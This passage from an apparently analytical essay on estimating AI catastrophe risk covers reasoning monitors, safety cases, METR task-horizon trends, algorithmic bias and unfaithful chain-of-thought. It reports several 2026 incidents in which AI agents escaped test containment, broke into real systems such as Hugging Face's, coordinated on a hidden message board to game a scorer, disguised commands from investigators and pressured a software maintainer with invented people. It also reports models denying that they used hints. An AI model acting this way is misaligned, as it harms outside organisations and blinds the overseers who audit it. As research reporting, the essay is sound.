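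OpenAI told Astra to misbehave in limited tests of whether monitors can detect faults that researchers create on purpose. The monitors sometimes missed the misbehaviour, so audits that depend on reading a model's reasoning are not yet reliable for the newest models. Even if such audits caught every deliberate fault, some doubt would remain, because a fault that arises by accident in training may be harder to find than one that researchers know how to create.

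Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could avoid the problem of models recognising tests. If researchers could find a dangerous aim in a model's internal calculations, the model could no longer hide it just by behaving well in tests. Some of this knowledge is already useful. In Chen and colleagues' study, the automated researchers made models more resistant to harmful requests partly by editing an internal pattern connected with refusal. But they already knew which behaviour they wanted to change, and finding an unknown aim is harder.

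Stronger evidence would come from predictions that researchers wrote down before testing a model. For example, they could examine a model after narrow training and, before asking it any questions, predict which unrelated behaviours had changed. If they could reliably predict cases like emergent misalignment this way, and do the same for a more capable model, an estimate should fall considerably. OpenAI says it is investigating ways to monitor models' internal activity as an alternative to reading their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations. Both are still research plans, so this evidence will take longer to obtain than better audits.

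Alignment methods that keep working as models grow stronger are closer to being achieved, at least for known faults. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but these were still far less capable than Astra. A more convincing experiment would be to choose a training method in advance and apply it unchanged to several generations of leading models. If serious misbehaviour stayed rare in realistic tests that the models did not recognise as tests, that would be evidence against the claim that today's methods will fail once systems become powerful, though weaker evidence than a test on a system that could take control.

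### Safety cases that outsiders can check

Someone also has to put the evidence together and decide whether it is enough. Other safety-critical industries use a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model has no dangerous aims, that it could not escape its restrictions if it did, or that people would stop it in time. Each claim would need its own evidence, and a reader could see which tests it depended on.

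OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes extending the idea to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complications.

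Several of the proposals address weaknesses that the experiments exposed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should measure how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work must stop. They should also avoid rewarding models for cheating and keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. If graders could see it, training might reward reasoning that merely looked innocent, which would make the chain of thought less useful to monitors. Other proposals include tamper-proof records of what agents do and live monitoring that can pause a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

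The people who approve the safety case would mostly work for the developer. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a review by several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto a run. Performance reviews for the managers in charge of the run, such as a research vice-president, would take the safety case into account. A veto is a safeguard if the managers use it, but outsiders can't tell whether a run was approved because the argument was sound or because the company was in a hurry.

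By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It also wrote that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that it therefore relied heavily on restricting what models could reach during research. The present safety argument thus depends largely on containment, which has to keep working as the models get better at finding security flaws.

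For a safety case to lower an outsider's estimate much, independent experts would need to see the evidence, run their own tests on the model and publish their objections. AISI and Apollo already do some of this, but Apollo had only three days with Astra, which was too little time for a firm conclusion. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. AISI plans to help developers agree on better practices, which it hopes will later inform formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

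## Capability trends, incidents and society's response

If developers rely on containment to keep AI safe, it matters how quickly the contained systems improve. METR tracks this by the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. Its staff time skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, give the same tasks to agents, and fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Human time serves here as a measure of difficulty, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

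*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the work with 228 tasks instead of 170. The rate for the whole period stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Time to reach a one-month task | Time to reach a one-year task |
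|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The last two columns extrapolate from 12 hours, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They count a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. AI would complete year-long software tasks half the time by late 2027 if the fastest trend continued, or by early 2030 if the slowest did. That difference hardly matters for an estimate that covers the whole century, but a halt in the trend would matter much more.

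METR calculated these doubling times before it corrected an error in March 2026. The correction was fairly small for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon fell from 5.3 hours to 4.9.

### Where the measurements stop

The best models can now do most of METR's tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. In January, the set had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR added its warning in May 2026, along with a result for Claude Mythos Preview, and had logged no newer update by early October. If METR's chart levels off, AI may have stopped improving, or METR may have run out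 of harder tasks.

The horizon also depends on how reliable the agent has to be. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours at a 50% chance of success, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was 49 minutes, so it grew by less than half between the two models, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The ranges are so wide that this difference may be chance, and METR finds that the two trends are very similar over longer periods. But the 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who can't check every result.

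### Reasons to expect slower change

An AI with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do a professional's daily work. METR compares its agents to a new hire who knows nothing about the project. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

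The fastest forecasts assume that AI will speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%.

If a 10% improvement in AI helps researchers make a further 5% improvement, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on, the improvements add up to only about 20%. If each improvement were instead larger than the last, progress would keep accelerating without any other help. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that these feedback loops are not yet strong enough for this but are getting stronger. They also consider that AI might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at most other valuable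 work.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. They expect companies to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to affect the economy gradually, but it is reassuring about control only if companies are slow because they are careful. In an IBM study from October 2026, reported in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), only 37% of executives said their rules for governing AI were designed to keep up with their use of agents. Slow adoption also offers little protection against systems that developers run in their own laboratories, where the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

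### Plateaus and pauses

A plateau would lower the estimate most if it showed that current methods cannot produce advanced AI. For example, someone who shares Ord's view that there is a 50% chance of advanced AI this century might give current methods a 40% chance of succeeding and, if those methods stall, give a new approach a one-in-six chance.

Suppose that AI makes no progress on suitably hard tasks for five years, even though developers keep adding computing power. Such a plateau might have a 5% chance if current methods will succeed, and a 50% chance if they won't. Seeing it would cut the chance that current methods succeed from 40% to about 6%, and the chance of advanced AI this century from 50% to about 22%. With Ord's estimate of a 20% chance of losing control, the overall risk would fall from 10% to about 4.4%.

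A single flat year would be much weaker evidence. If such a year had a 30% chance of occurring when current methods had not stalled and a 60% chance when they had, the risk would fall only to 7.5%. Even someone certain that current methods had stalled would put the risk at 3.3%, because a new approach might work later in the century. To lower the estimate much further, they would need to see new approaches fail as well, which could take decades.

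A deliberate pause would stop progress whether or not the methods worked. If a three-year pause delays everything by three years, it prevents only the catastrophes that would have happened in the last three years of the century. Ord's 10% estimate would fall to about 9.7% if advanced AI were equally likely to arrive at any time. If it would otherwise arrive within twenty years, the delay would not change the century's risk.

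The benefit depends on how people use the time. If three years of safety research cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 15%, the overall risk would fall to 7.5%.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May. Agents in training, which were supposed to work alone and offline, found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

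The tests were hacking exercises, some of them impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, shared login details they had found and debated tactics. Some refused to take part. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

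The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the automated scorer to check their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. OpenAI later added that some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. Other agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's products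 or customer data.

Some agents set their own exercises aside and collected access, information and credentials for the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, and nobody had set up the situation to produce it. But the agents sought these things to pass a test, and their activity died down after many of their runs ended. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will gather power when it helps with a task than evidence that they will try to keep it.

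OpenAI believes its existing safeguards would have helped. Its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests, but OpenAI later found that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Giving the models the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get can also cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results suggest that people already know how to prevent many such incidents, provided developers turn the safeguards on where they matter most. However, OpenAI measured these effects with the benefit of hindsight.

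Wijk and colleagues spent only six days investigating at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the tested agents had successfully disguised some of their commands as different ones. The disguises were small in scale, but a more capable group of agents could make transcripts much less useful to investigators.

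### Breaches found at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected.

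The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. It recognised that the system was real but did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not.
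- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That is reasonable for a model that believed it was in a simulation, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that the company was real. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic says three cases are too few to establish a trend.

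AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the rate of 10 in 122 does not apply to ordinary use. It does not yet know how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

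METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that a Google Gemini model broke into three companies in May and that an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government Medicare statistics portal in June.

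### Incidents reported since October

Developers have continued to disclose incidents. According to Cross, Anthropic reported on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions and exploited a flaw in a state website to avoid paying for data.

On 20 October, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. When researchers moved the agents to a copy of the site, some noticed and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says it was using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

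In November, OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure would have caused a new fault, another example of how hard it is to predict the effects of training.

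### Have the preconditions for catastrophe appeared?

Less than a year before these disclosures, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that none of the preconditions for an AI catastrophe had appeared: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and misalignment that was lethal and impossible to correct. He wrote that every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025 had come from people, and that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after one or two rounds.

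His point about self-improvement still has some force, because Cunningham and colleagues do not think AI progress can sustain itself yet either. But two of his main pieces of evidence are weak. He shows that annual spending on AI research grew from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. Gains on an exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%, whereas METR's time horizons, which have no maximum, grew faster in the same years.

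He also presents a curve of AI progress that shows no sudden acceleration. But he calculated the curve from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes performance rises smoothly with computing power, so it would have been smooth even if AI had started to improve itself.

The incidents of 2026 also weaken his claim about strategic awareness. Hundreds of agents divided up work, reasoned about how they would be scored and experimented with disguising their actions. Nothing they did was lethal, and OpenAI stopped them, so his third precondition is still unmet.

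The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out before the summer's incidents, judged that current systems could not cause loss of control. Whether this still holds depends on how loss of control is defined. A United Nations scientific panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Hindustan Times summit that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. In July, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents and then regained it. If the term means a loss that people have no clear way to reverse, nobody has shown that the report was wrong.

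### Does the response outweigh the warning?

An incident can raise the estimated probability that AI systems will act outside their instructions. If people respond well, it can also lower another part of the risk estimate, the probability that such actions will go uncorrected.

Carlsmith's calculation illustrates both effects. If the incidents raised his 65% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage to 80%, and nothing else changed, his overall risk estimate would rise from 5.1% to 6.3%. If the response also lowered his 40% chance that such harm grows into permanent disempowerment to 30%, the estimate would fall to 4.7%. Lowering that chance to 32.5% instead would exactly offset the increase from the incidents.

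How quickly people notice incidents is one measure of the response:

| Incident | Activity began | What uncovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | 26 May | Security alert on 19 July | 54 days |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April | Review of old records in late July | About three months |
| Agents act without authorisation at AISI | 25 July | Security alert on 28 July | 3 days |

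AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert. OpenAI's delay is more worrying because the company had earlier warnings and missed or failed to act on some of them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The summer's incidents were visible and survivable, like the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues expected, but people at OpenAI did not stop in time despite an early sign.

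Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in many more tests. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic also temporarily halted some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

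The companies lost time and money during these pauses, so the pauses are better evidence of concern than public statements. But the companies paused after outsiders had been harmed, and they decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging because the company acted on its own tests. It would be even more encouraging if outsiders could enforce such decisions when a competitor was about to release a similar model.

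The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so it should lower an estimate only slightly until companies follow it even when doing so hurts their business. Laws can compel reluctant companies, but only within their jurisdiction, and Tribune Online notes that no binding global body regulates AI development. It is also often unclear whether the developer, the business using an AI agent or someone else is liable for what the agent does. A law would be stronger evidence if a regulator had used it to stop a dangerous training run.

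Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). One of the investigators of the July attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last such warning.

Estimates like Ord's already allow for some response, and so far the response has been quick in some places and slow in others. This record should slightly lower the estimate of anyone who expected developers to ignore the danger entirely, and raise the estimate of anyone who expected them to act at the first sign.

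### When the absence of disaster is evidence of safety

El Louadi argues that people should become more sceptical of the danger after sixty years without the preconditions for catastrophe. Whether they should depends on how likely those preconditions were to appear, and to be noticed, in that time if the danger was real.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents are breaking into outside systems, and nobody has reported it. If q is the chance that someone would have noticed, then

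odds after hearing nothing = odds before × (1 − q)

If an incident had a 90% chance of being noticed, hearing of none lowers the probability that one happened from 50% to 9%. If the chance of noticing was 10%, the probability falls only to 47%. Before July 2026, the chance of noticing seems to have been low. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the break-ins, and Anthropic found them only because it went looking. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

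For most of El Louadi's sixty years, no computer could have taken control of anything, so those years would have passed without incident whether or not advanced AI was going to be dangerous. A decade without incident would be much stronger evidence if AI systems could do serious harm and people were watching them closely.

People can also mistake other failures for AI incidents. After technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. Counting such failures as AI incidents would make the record misleading, just as leaving out real ones would.

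Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. If no takeover has happened by September 2027, that will be only weak evidence against him, because he was describing what agents could do, and developers may have contained them. Testing the most capable agents on a sealed copy of a large network would check his claim more directly. If they failed to take over the network even with plenty of time and computing power, his warning would look much less plausible.

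A falling rate of serious incidents would be more informative about this century's risk if independent investigators searched every major developer's records, and if agents were becoming more capable and doing more work at the same time. The number of published incidents would also fall if developers stopped reporting them, but that would be no reason to lower an estimate of the risk.

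## Bias and harm to individuals as evidence about how AI fails

For more than a decade, researchers have studied AI systems that treat people unfairly. Most of these systems were far too simple to threaten humanity, but some people see them as a warning. They argue that developers who can't keep prejudice out of a program that sorts patients or job applicants are unlikely to control a much more powerful system. The strength of that argument depends on why the simpler systems failed, how long it took people to notice, and whether anyone could fix them.

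### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

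The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Patients whose risk scores were in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

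The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, possibly because of poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, and a developer who checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong.

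Doctors could have corrected the scores, because the hospital asked them to consider everyone in the top 45%, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. By that measure, the doctors closed about a tenth of the gap between those two figures.

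The repair was simple once someone had found the cause. The manufacturer confirmed in its own data on 3.7 million patients that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the same kind of algorithm but trained it to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used this software, too, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how well the model worked overall.

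Both cases support the premise that people may not notice and correct a problem in time. A badly chosen goal passed the kind of test the developer used, and the people supervising the system mostly followed it. But the health-care algorithm did nothing to stop anyone from changing its goal. People who worry about losing control of AI expect a capable agent to try to stop such a change, and a program that only produces a score can't show whether they are right.

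### When reasonable goals conflict

Obermeyer and colleagues could repair the algorithm because there was a better target. Sometimes, though, people want several things that no system can provide together.

The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

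Suppose a tool flags some people as likely to reoffend. Its precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and its detection rate is the share of reoffenders it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend but whom it flags anyway. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how these are related. If p is the base rate of reoffending in a group, then

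false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

If two groups have different base rates, and the tool has the same precision and detection rate for both, their false-positive rates have to differ. For example, suppose that both precision and detection are 70%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 140 |
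| Total flagged, if 70% of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged who don't reoffend | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To lower group A's false-positive rate to 7.5% without lowering precision, the tool would have to detect only 17.5% of the group's reoffenders. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were rearrested. If the tool had the same precision and detection rate for both groups, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants.

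In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a more general result about scores. They set three conditions: a score must mean the same thing in both groups, people who reoffend must get the same average score in both groups, and the same must hold for people who don't reoffend. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies to human judges as much as to computers.

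*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution by showing that a tool like COMPAS can give scores that mean the same in both groups and, separately, recommendations with equal error rates. But Chouldechova's equation still applies to the recommendations. If the tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders in both groups, 70% of the people it flags in group A reoffend, compared with only 37% in group B.

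The base rates may be misleading too. Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out that police may be more likely to decide unfairly that people from minorities have broken their parole, in a paper that Stoyanovich and Wood assign to students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A tool that predicts such decisions can meet the usual standards of fairness and still preserve the bias.

A theorem is true whether or not AI is heading for disaster, so its likelihood ratio is exactly one and it should not change an estimate of the risk. This theorem does show that "do what people want" is an incomplete instruction, because someone has to decide which kind of error matters more. The conflict does not get worse as systems improve. If precision and detection were both 90%, the false-positive rates in the example would be 10% and 2.5%, and the difference between the groups would shrink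 from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5.

### Prejudice that survived training

Developers can also choose a sensible goal but fail to train a model for every situation where it matters. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed this for racial prejudice. The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, and in standard American English. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as two beginning "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers then asked the models to predict what the writer was like, without ever mentioning race.

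Researchers tested twelve versions of five models, including GPT-4. The models associated African American English with words like "lazy" and "dirty", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. No real court would decide a case on such evidence, but employers already use AI to screen applicants, and it may read some of their writing.

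Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using people's ratings of its answers. They scored the words that each model associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| When the prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

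The first change is large, and the second is small enough to be due to chance. Someone who tested only the first kind of prompt would conclude that the training had nearly solved the problem.

Hofmann and colleagues write that the training teaches models to conceal their racism. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the training changed answers to questions that name a race and had little effect on anything else. Hofmann and colleagues note that developers tested for open racism and had no measures against the hidden kind. So the study is good evidence that training can leave faults that developers don't test for, but it does little to show that a model would hide a fault on purpose.

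The problem may also enter at several stages of development. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the filters developers use to clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, leaving it in as little as 0.007% of documents in some major collections. The models that score answers during later training also tend to give standard English higher scores. A developer who corrected only one stage could easily leave much of the prejudice in place.

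### Have newer models improved?

All the models in the 2024 study are now old. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gap between open and hidden bias remains but is much smaller in some newer models.

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models questions such as which of two people has trouble remembering things. The text didn't give enough information to answer, so the correct response was "unknown". One version of the text named the two groups, such as old and young people, while the other gave only a clue, such as wrinkles or smooth skin. The researchers measured bias on a scale where 0 means no preference for the stereotype and 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer.

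When the text named the groups, the eight models with publicly available weights had an average bias of 0.05 and correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time. When the text gave only a clue, their average bias was 0.31 and they correctly answered "unknown" only 27% of the time. When they guessed, about 71% of their answers fitted the stereotype. They did well when the clue was irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, so the format of the questions does not explain the difference.

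Three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did much better, with bias between 0.03 and 0.10 when there was only a clue. Vedula and colleagues tested these three on only 600 questions, but the result is still evidence that training on human text does not inevitably produce hidden bias.

Bias was lowest for gender, which fairness researchers have studied most, and highest for caste, which earlier tests of implicit bias had left out. Giving the eight models five worked examples cut overall bias from 0.31 to 0.06, but caste bias was still 0.23. Varieties of English from outside North America have also had little testing, and *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends Hofmann and colleagues' method to Nigerian English. Developers seem to be fairly good at reducing the biases that people measure.

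Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, looked at the effect of letting models reason before they answer. Their test asks a model to match words with groups, for example by pairing each of a list of words about careers and families with a man's or a woman's name. A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias either way. These are the averages for fifteen stereotypes:

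| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For OpenAI, the comparison uses two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning reduced bias most for notorious stereotypes, such as the association of Black people with guilt, and had almost no effect on associations with skin tone or body weight. It did not reduce bias for words unrelated to social groups. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model recognise when it should avoid a stereotype. If so, the underlying association remains and could affect answers whenever the model fails to recognise such a situation.

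In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets for traits like intelligence and politeness. The models rated African American English less favourably, and the gap grew when they saw both tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants. The researchers then trained models to give both tweets in a pair the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated the tweets separately, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

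The evidence on whether hidden bias grows with a model's size is mixed. Hofmann and colleagues found more hidden prejudice in larger models, although these models were also better at understanding the dialect and showed less open prejudice. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) also found that implicit bias increased with training data and model size. But in Vedula and colleagues' tests, a model with 120 billion parameters was about as biased as one with 20 billion, and Google's model was the least biased of those tested. None of these studies tested the most capable models of autumn 2026, so they can't show whether those models still have the problem.

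### Explanations that leave out the cause

When a model gives a biased answer, its explanation can leave out the real reason, as Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the models gave stereotyped answers to questions about short stories and justified them with other details from the stories.

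*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later experiments in which newer reasoning models also used a hint to reach their answer and explicitly denied having seen one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint, while *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) disagrees. A student who glimpses a neighbour's answer and then works through the problem has produced real reasoning, but she has left out something important.

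The omission matters for oversight because a loan officer who reads a sensible explanation for rejecting an applicant can't tell from it whether the applicant's dialect affected the decision. She could find out by changing only the dialect and seeing whether the decision changes. Testers can check for bias this way because they know which detail to vary. Testing for an unknown aim that might affect a model's behaviour only in rare circumstances is much harder.

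Turpin and colleagues' finding should therefore make people less confident in safety arguments that depend on reading a model's reasoning. It adds little for anyone who has already accounted for the monitoring problems with GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model.

### Sycophancy and harm to chatbot users

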